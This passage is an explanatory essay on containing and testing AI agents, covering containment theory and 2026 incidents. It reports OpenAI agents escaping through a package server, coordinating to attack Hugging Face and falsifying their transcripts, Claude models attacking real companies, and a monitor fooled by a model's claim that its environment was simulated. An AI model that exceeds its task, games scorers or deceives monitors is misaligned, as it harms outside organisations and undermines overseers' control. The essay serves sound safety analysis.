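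Replays also have built-in limits. A simulator supplied the results of the models' commands, and tasks meant for older models probably include few of the harder jobs people would give Astra because it was more capable.

Looking inside a model could in principle reveal an unwritten suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers can train a "probe", a small program to detect a concept in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. They can also "steer" the model by changing those numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which steering reduced evaluation-aware behaviour. But the commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, points out that when Anthropic steered that model, it mentioned tests less often while its unspoken awareness changed little. A tester who relied on the chain of thought would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.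 In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, steering also worked less well than a plain sentence in the prompt. For now, these methods can help check other evidence but can't replace it.

Monitoring after release avoids much of the problem because the tasks are real and the users unpredictable. But a monitor that only records misbehaviour may find it only after the harm is done, and a model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In a trial, a new Anthropic monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards missed the most serious of the company's 2026 incidents because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the same kind of behaviour.

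Developers can also turn what they find into new tests. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so Anthropic has added one. Future models may learn to behave well in that exercise without learning the general rule. Anthropic also expects that its tests have other gaps.

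## Can any sandbox hold a system more capable than its builders?

Unlike a misleading score, which testers can correct later, an attack that has left the sandbox can't be undone. As models get better at finding flaws in software, sandbox builders may have to contain a system that understands computer security better than they do. Philosophers and computer scientists asked whether that is possible long before any model could attack a network.

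### Watching without letting anything out

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered building advanced AI inside a simulated world, where people could study it before deciding whether to give it access to the real one. He concluded, as quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a simulation from which no information escapes is "impossible, or at least pointless". People can learn about the system only by observing it, and whatever they observe is information that has left the simulation.

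The people watching can also open the box, and a system that understood them well enough might persuade them to. Chalmers therefore wanted to limit what the system could learn about its makers. Frontier models don't meet that condition, because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing. Chalmers still thought boxes had better prospects with early systems, and that even an imperfect simulation was almost certainly safer than starting with a robot.

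Tests vary enormously in how much information they let out of the sandbox. A capture-the-flag run that reports only pass or fail releases one bit. The number of steps completed in AISI's 32-step attack has 33 possible values, or about 5 bits. It is hard to see how a model could manipulate anyone with 5 bits. A transcript contains many thousands of times more information, but testers need the transcript to find out whether the model cheated. If the sandbox releases only a score, nobody can check the result properly.

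In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined a less extreme design, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered it safer than an AI that can act freely, but still not very safe, because users might fall for a trap in an answer, give in to manipulation or come to depend on the oracle.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, cite a role-playing game as evidence that such manipulation could work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI in a box and persuaded people playing its guards to let him out, even though they had a financial reason to refuse. Other players later did the same. This is weak evidence about a real laboratory, because the guards knew no AI would escape. A developer can also require several people to approve any new connection. Still, Babcock and colleagues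 think that above some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted system, and that above a higher level, even its log files need careful handling.

### Containment as a security problem

Babcock and colleagues mostly treat the box as a problem in computer security. They imagine a very capable system trained to get high scores in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside a Mario game. The system might do the same, then find a flaw in the computer running the game, and end up on a server with an internet connection. It could take each step just to raise its score, without any desire for freedom.

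A container for such a system would have to do six things:

- block every unintended channel in or out, including data left on a disk by an earlier test
- keep the logs accurate and out of the system's control
- run checks that stop the system if it misbehaves, and that it can't remove or study in detail
- let testers repeat a run exactly
- return the hardware to a clean state afterwards
- keep simultaneous tests from communicating with each other

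An air gap, which disconnects the computer from every network, helps with only some of these requirements. It doesn't keep the logs accurate or the hardware clean. Developers may also make unofficial connections to get around technical problems, and computers give off radio signals that can carry information. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, but they thought existing tools and a few new components could. Inspect now partly meets these requirements by keeping its records outside the sandbox and starting a fresh sandbox for each run. A package server shared between runs, like the one OpenAI used until July 2026, makes the last requirement much harder to meet.

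Because a capable system may find flaws that nobody knows about, Babcock and colleagues recommend several layers of protection. The system can attack an outer layer only after it has broken through an inner one, and alarms in the outer layers give the developers a chance to stop it in between.

Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment measures by how much they burden developers. "Light" measures are about as burdensome as adopting a new piece of software, "medium" ones noticeably slow the work, and "heavy" ones severely limit what developers can do with the system. They thought light measures were enough for the research of their time, but probably not for a system that could improve itself. Most earlier proposals were heavy, and they doubted that a project facing competition would adopt them. A good enough sandbox might therefore go unused, because a developer that is behind its rivals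 has a strong reason to choose a lighter one.

### A proof that no harm checker is perfect

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) approaches the question mathematically. The argument received wide press coverage after the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in January 2021. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The paper defines containing one as stopping it from acting whenever its actions would harm people and letting it act otherwise.

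That requires a checker, called Harm(R, D), that can take any program R and any input D and always determine in a finite time whether running R on D would harm people. The proof shows that no such checker can exist.

It relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

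The proof then has five steps:

1. Suppose that the perfect checker, Harm, exists.
2. Take any program T and input I, without knowing whether T will finish.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. T can't harm anyone while it runs, because it is only calculating and has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T finishes, and only then.
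5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T finishes, and if it is no, T runs forever.

Since this works for every T and I, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. To determine whether the matching HaltHarm program is dangerous, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

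Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and encounter any input, so its checker would have to handle every case. The same limit applies to properties other than harm. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to whether an AI system has the goals its makers intended.

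### What the proof leaves open

The proof is sound, but its conclusion is much narrower than the title of the Max Planck Society's announcement, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, suggests. The proof concerns a checker that is right about every program, whereas a tester has to contain only one program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that Turing's result still allows a procedure that gives the right answer for some programs. For example, a program that prints one word and stops will clearly finish. *On Controllability of AI* also notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, although it concludes on other grounds that powerful AI can't be contained.

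Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but show that developers could in principle build provably aligned systems from parts already proved aligned. This is little help in testing today's frontier models, which are trained rather than assembled from such parts.

The proof also rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. It is still possible to build a checker that blocks everything it can't prove harmless within an hour. Such a checker will never let a harmful action through, but it will also block many harmless ones, which counts as failure under the definition that Alfonseca and colleagues use. That much unnecessary blocking would infuriate a customer, but testers can tolerate it for two weeks.

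Time limits also make the proof matter less in practice. The halting problem is unsolvable because some programs might run forever, whereas testers set a limit on time or tokens. Melo and colleagues want developers to guarantee that every AI system stops after a finite number of steps. In principle, testers can find out what a limited run will do by running it in isolation, which is roughly what a sandboxed test does. They still don't learn what the model would do with different inputs after release.

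Most importantly, isolation works without predicting what a program will do. A computer with no connection to anything else can't attack another computer over a network, whatever program it runs. The proof relies on isolation in step 4, where T is harmless because it has no contact with the world. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that a superintelligence could be completely isolated, for instance in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but they object that its owners would then give up its benefits. That objection is serious for a finished product but much weaker for a test, which only needs to produce results.

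Alfonseca and colleagues also consider formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended. They reject it for superintelligence because it works only for restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. Testers could, however, try to verify the sandbox instead of the model, because a sandbox is a fixed program whose designers can keep its most important parts small. But the proof would hold only if the hardware behaved as expected, and Babcock and colleagues warn that some calculations can cause hardware glitches that corrupt a computer's memory.

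*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), concludes that the proof doesn't rule out practical safety work. Alfonseca and colleagues partly agree. They note that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people have good reason to feel safe using their phones. They doubt that anyone could have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't show it. The answer would have to come from evidence about particular systems and sandboxes.

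### How safe is safe enough?

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* that current models can break out of SandboxEscapeBench's containers by exploiting their known weaknesses. Testers can therefore no longer count on a model to miss an ordinary mistake in the setup, though the result doesn't show that a model would escape from a carefully built and updated sandbox.

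Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, is pessimistic about the longer term. He told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it remains hard to build a secure box for "a thing that is much smarter than you". The builders have to close every way out, because a single one is enough for the model to escape. Even a much smarter model can't escape a sandbox that has no flaws, but builders rarely know that theirs has none. They can have an existing model search the sandbox for flaws before they test its successor, which helps most when the successor is only a little more capable.

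Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, which tests AI models for security risks, drew a similar lesson from the July 2026 break-out at OpenAI. In an AFP report carried as ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), he argued that developers don't know how to control their models reliably or prevent such escapes completely. He expects this to get harder as models become better at hiding what they do. His evidence is about models that escaped their sandboxes, so it counts more against the sandboxes developers were using than against any they could build.

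In the same report, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said developers should treat test environments with the same care as laboratories that handle dangerous viruses and bacteria. He still wants testers to reduce the models' safeguards. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested cutting the internet connection entirely. Dan Lahav, who heads Irregular and so has a commercial interest in the answer, thought the risk was manageable, though he expects more capable systems to be harder to supervise.

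The laboratory comparison is useful because scientists can keep a virus behind sealed doors without predicting how it will mutate. Unlike a virus, though, a capable model might study its containment for weaknesses. Testers also have some advantages over laboratory scientists, since they can pause an agent, examine its records and run it again from an earlier point.

The number of runs also affects how strong the containment has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets through each of two layers in 1% of runs, and that the layers fail independently. It would get through both in 0.01% of runs, or about 14 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. A third independent layer of the same strength would reduce the expected number of escapes to about 0.14. In practice the layers wouldn't be fully independent, because an agent skilled enough to break one is more likely to break the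 next. The real number would therefore probably be higher.

Chalmers's argument and the impossibility proof therefore count against promises of perfect safety. Chalmers shows that a box can't be both useful and completely sealed, and the proof shows that no program can make up for this by perfectly separating harmful actions from harmless ones. Chan's and Ladish's doubts apply to the more practical claim that a sandbox which held one model will hold the next. Developers should take these doubts seriously whenever a model's hacking ability improves sharply.

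Babcock and colleagues' layered design and Lohn's laboratory standard support the claim that a sandbox can be safe enough for a given model and test. That claim is much easier to defend for a puzzle on a single machine with no network, even if the model is very capable, than for a long test with live internet access. If the model is better at finding flaws than anyone who checked the sandbox, the developer may have to make that test less realistic or not run it at all.

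## What went wrong in the tests of 2026?

The break-outs of 2026 were more ordinary than the theory of superintelligence might suggest. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in a package server, after staff had seen several warnings. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection left open because of a misunderstanding between the company and its outside evaluator. Both companies were running the tests to make their models safer to release, but other organisations suffered the damage.

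### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each ask an agent to attack a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI gave the tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol and to a research model of similar size. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had no plans to release it. For the tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal package server.

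The trouble had started in May, during training. OpenAI reports that on 8 May it unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive without internet access. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, using the credentials OpenAI had given all of them for installing software. By 26 May, the agents had an improvised message board and had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

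OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened, and they made several decisions before they understood the whole:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still getting out through the server in June |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
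| 4–6 July | The package server stopped working, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes it knew about |
| 7 July | A working server | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 16–17 July | A public notice from Hugging Face about an intrusion | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data |
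| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders already knew that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to reach other systems, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. They didn't learn until 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of the server on 26 June. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from later runs and used other flaws, but it could have led to a thorough investigation eight days earlier. OpenAI says that even after the outage, its incident response leaders didn't know how significant the message board was. It accepts that some of the early signs could have triggered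 a faster response.

The restart on 7 July is easier to understand, since OpenAI had removed the shared credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and reported one of them to the server's maker. But it still let agents use a rebuilt version of the software they had just taken over. Minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI couldn't have known about the flaw they used this time, but it had good reason to expect another, because agents in the same evaluation had recently found a new flaw in the same product.

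Over the next three days, the agents found access keys that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these keys and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure, took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another company and someone's application on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or its customers' data.

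Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an alert about separate attacks on its own research systems. Its staff sent Hugging Face the credentials they had found, and connected the two cases when Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It might have taken even longer to discover what the agents had done if they hadn't also attacked its own systems.

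### The impossible tasks

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, and no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them (22%). Yet tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent stops once it solves its task, but if the task has no solution, it can only give up or look for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure, because models had produced correct answers to the other 78% of the tasks. Perhaps models reached some of those answers by an unintended route, or the estimate is too high. Any impossible tasks were unintentional. It can be difficult to tell whether a flaw is exploitable, so testers can't easily remove all the faulty tasks in advance.

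OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. It had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers get, to measure the most the agents could do. That was sensible for a capability test, but it gave agents stuck on impossible tasks a long time to explore the system around them, and some ran for days.

### What METR and Redwood found

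OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

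The agents developed a fairly elaborate division of labour. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the group. Agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway.

OpenAI explains the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues say the hundreds of agents involved mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags they needed, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed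 without the attack, using the flags they already had.

Because the agents believed in this check, they also researched ways to change their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, all of them small trials. But OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different records from those the investigators received, but this is unclear from either account. This matters because testers rely on transcripts to check suspicious scores.

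The investigators had unusually good access for the field. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke with nine of its researchers. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice and worked there for six days in total. The extra time changed the result considerably. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received nearly 1,200 from a broader search, and they estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

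Their report still leaves some of the most important questions about the incident unanswered. They had agreed with OpenAI not to cover the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for fixing the problem. The period they examined began on 26 June, which excluded the signs in May, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. They couldn't run the research model themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

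The three investigators had far more text than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis. These agents made errors that sometimes took a long time to catch, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents were thinking.

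METR took no payment from OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this worry affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs and stopped all its cyber tests. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic notified all three on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

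The tests were capture-the-flag exercises in environments that Irregular supplied. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but they didn't limit where it could look for the flag. The machines were actually connected to the internet, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
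|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
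| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The prompt's false statement that Claude had no internet access made the open connection more dangerous, because a model that believes it is offline has a reason to treat every website it finds as simulated. Anthropic thinks that Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had been accurate, and that it probably wouldn't have gone online at all if the prompt had listed which systems were part of the exercise.

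That seems likely for some of the runs, but Mythos 5 had plenty of contrary evidence. It needed an account to publish its software and an email address to open the account, and it spent a long time trying to get a phone number so that it could set up the email address. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that the registry was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but then dismissed this concern, partly because it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged.

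The newest of the three models behaved best. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The incidents involved different scenarios and evidence, and the research model had broken into a company before it stopped.

### Other cases up to November

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed its own cases, from tests of the models' abilities. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches* (2026) names the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that one agent created fake online identities to try to get into secure systems. Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026) adds that an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. The institute's rate of 10 cases in 122 runs can't be compared with Anthropic's 6 in 141,006,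 because the institute's agents were online, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably never had an internet connection.

Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* focuses on the deceit in these cases. This matters for test design because it shows that an agent with internet access can manipulate people as well as machines.

OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests on the same day as the institute. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the agents disclosed that day broke into a real website. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), a brief second-hand survey, lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose agents left test environments and reached outside organisations in July and August.

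In October, Trajectory Labs, an outside AI research company, ran an experiment, apparently with a Google model, to see how agents behave when their task has no solution. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, the company told the agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The problems supposedly belonged to FrontierMath, a test set run by the research group Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records.

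Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy for the agents to probe, along with a hotline for writing to its staff. In three hours, the decoy received 36,411 requests and the hotline 487 messages. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, but some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. Google didn't run the experiment, so it shows more about impossible tasks and live websites than about Google's own testing. It also repeated OpenAI's problem three months after OpenAI had made that problem public, except that Trajectory Labs had made the task impossible deliberately.

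Two later reports describe attempts to get out of sandboxes. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 6 November that an internal OpenAI research model had lost its approved connection and then tried to create its own route to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* mentions a claim by the AI company Cohere that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so independent confirmation would be useful.

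Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases there were. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Security teams use "incident" for anything from a blocked request to a stolen database, so that figure isn't a count of break-ins. In a 16 November lawsuit, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

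### A broken barrier and an open door

OpenAI's agents discovered flaws that the makers of the package server didn't know about, and used them to defeat controls OpenAI had deliberately put in place. Anthropic's models had a way out that was already open. They needed only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic says that none of them deliberately tried to escape. The UK AI Security Institute had intentionally left its test environment open.

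Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A simple connection test before each run could have revealed Anthropic's open connection. Somebody would have had to attack OpenAI's package server as skilfully as the agents did to find its flaws in advance, so removing the server was a better solution than repairing it. If testers open the connection themselves, they depend almost entirely on the agent's judgement and on somebody watching.

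The two companies also disagree about how much to blame their models. In an alignment failure, the model pursues something its developers don't want, despite having enough information to tell that it shouldn't. In an operational failure, people set up the test badly or respond badly when something goes wrong. Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools.) It reasoned that the models had a false but arguably reasonable belief and were only doing the task they had been given.

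This reading fits the research model's run fairly well, but not the runs of Opus 4.7, which realised that the company was real and attacked it anyway. In two of the four runs, it decided that the real company was part of the exercise. Anthropic's later reruns of the worst case also count against its first reading, because clearer evidence barely changed the model's behaviour. The operational failure let the models reach real companies, but some of them kept going because they were poorly aligned.

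OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned, but it describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. Its review of the models' training makes the incident look less exceptional. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and probing of the systems around the task both became more common during the training runs behind the incident.

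The agents that set up the July message board had trained while the earlier one existed. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the use of improvised channels and probably made the idea more obvious to them. If so, the problem was already developing when the signs appeared in May, and every week that OpenAI kept training the model with a usable way out risked teaching it to look for one.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI stresses that this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking somebody without authorisation. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that 700 agents would organise such an attack. But by 5 July it knew that agents in the same evaluation had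 taken over the server between them and the internet, and that was enough to foresee another escape.

Fifteen state attorneys general also wrote to OpenAI. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that they criticised the company for running the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking. This objection is weaker, because a test of hacking ability needs those filters off. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one OpenAI "released", but OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used it.

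A better version of the objection is that a test could let an agent attack its assigned target freely and still stop it from attacking anything else. OpenAI has a reviewing model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them, and later found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it was tried on. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure during ExploitGym also fell more than a hundredfold in some experiments. OpenAI had these tools for its customers but didn't use them in the tests where the models were most dangerous.

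OpenAI replied to California that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't excuse OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the run continue after it received an alert about its agents. None of the other three is known to have done this.

### What the testers changed

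OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment on 20 July, moved all the affected work into microVMs and at first blocked every outgoing connection. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. It also paused some training while it rebuilt its defences.

The most important change may be in what staff have to do after an alert. On 27 June, the on-call staff let the run continue because they didn't think they needed to stop it. OpenAI now expects teams to pause the work after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It also now uses software to monitor the reasoning and actions of its frontier models in training and tests, and aims to warn staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Serious alerts reach someone at any hour.

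OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing the details of the attack. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down every run of a particular test at once and to stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. It has started using its own models to search its research systems for flaws, so that it finds them before future agents do.

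Outsiders should eventually be able to check some of this. ITPro reports that under the agreements OpenAI announced in November, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. That work would cover training, where the signs appeared in May and which METR and Redwood had to leave out of their first investigation.

Anthropic's plans focus more on checking. It promised to watch test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and examine its contractors' environments more rigorously. It also invited METR to review the incidents with access to all the transcripts. These measures, like the UK institute's stricter rule on internet access, are inexpensive compared with OpenAI's rebuilding, as one would expect when the main fault was access left open.

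### Was haste a cause?

No published account shows that haste caused any of these incidents. OpenAI attributes its own to unknown software flaws, faulty tasks, how it trained its models and a poor response to early signs. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and adds that a test containing only fictional companies can easily seem low-risk. People who think a test is harmless may skip checks even when they have plenty of time.

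California comes closest to blaming haste. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result" of OpenAI's alleged culture of rapid development (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has tested this claim, which is about the company in general and doesn't by itself explain why particular people made particular decisions.

The best reason to suspect time pressure is that OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken control of a central server. Two days was too little time to investigate everything the agents had done, but the staff may have believed they had fixed the problem. OpenAI also never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so there was no release date to meet. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, could more plausibly have had a deadline,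 but it ran only about 5% of the agents involved. Researchers can also be in a hurry without a planned release, especially when competitors are training similar models.

Settling the question would require the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed the 27 June alert and the 7 July restart, as well as the schedule they were working to. METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine the company's response. California has subpoenaed records, and complains in its lawsuit that OpenAI sent mostly blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders.

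## Why would a developer cut testing short?

A developer can have a commercial reason to shorten its tests even if everyone who works there would prefer all companies to test fully. Suppose two developers have each finished a model, and each can either test it fully or test it briefly and release it earlier. The market is worth 10, and they split it evenly if they release at the same time. If only one releases early, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. A developer that tests briefly also takes on an expected cost k, which is the added chance of an accident multiplied by what an accident would cost the developer, for instance in lawsuits and lost customers.

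One developer's earnings then depend on both choices:

| | Rival tests fully | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 5 | 2 |
| Developer tests briefly | 8 − k | 5 − k |

Against a rival that tests fully, short testing is the better choice if 8 − k is more than 5. Against a rival that tests briefly, it is the better choice if 5 − k is more than 2. Both conditions mean that k is below 3. If k is 1, each developer does better with short testing whatever the other does, and both end up with 4 instead of 5. Neither gains customers, because they still release at the same time.

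This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If k is above 3, each developer does better by testing fully whatever its rival does, so the developers don't need an agreement.

### What makes short testing expensive

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies usually make safe products because of market forces, liability and regulation. They argued that these incentives seem weaker in AI than in other industries.

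Customers raise k if they leave a developer whose model turns out to be unsafe. But most customers can't judge a model's safety before they buy it, and if they learn only from accidents, the first one may be very bad. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a simple model in which a developer that ignores safety is found out with some probability and then earns nothing.

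In the two-developer example, let p be that probability, and assume that being found out is the only drawback of short testing and that the rival doesn't pick up the lost customers. Against a rival that tests fully, a developer then does better by testing briefly if 8(1 − p) is more than 5, or p is below 37.5%. Against a rival that also tests briefly, it does better if 5(1 − p) is more than 2, or p is below 60%. Between 37.5% and 60%, each developer does best by copying the other, so full testing by both becomes stable, though short testing by both remains so. Each developer's choice then depends on whether it trusts the other to test fully.

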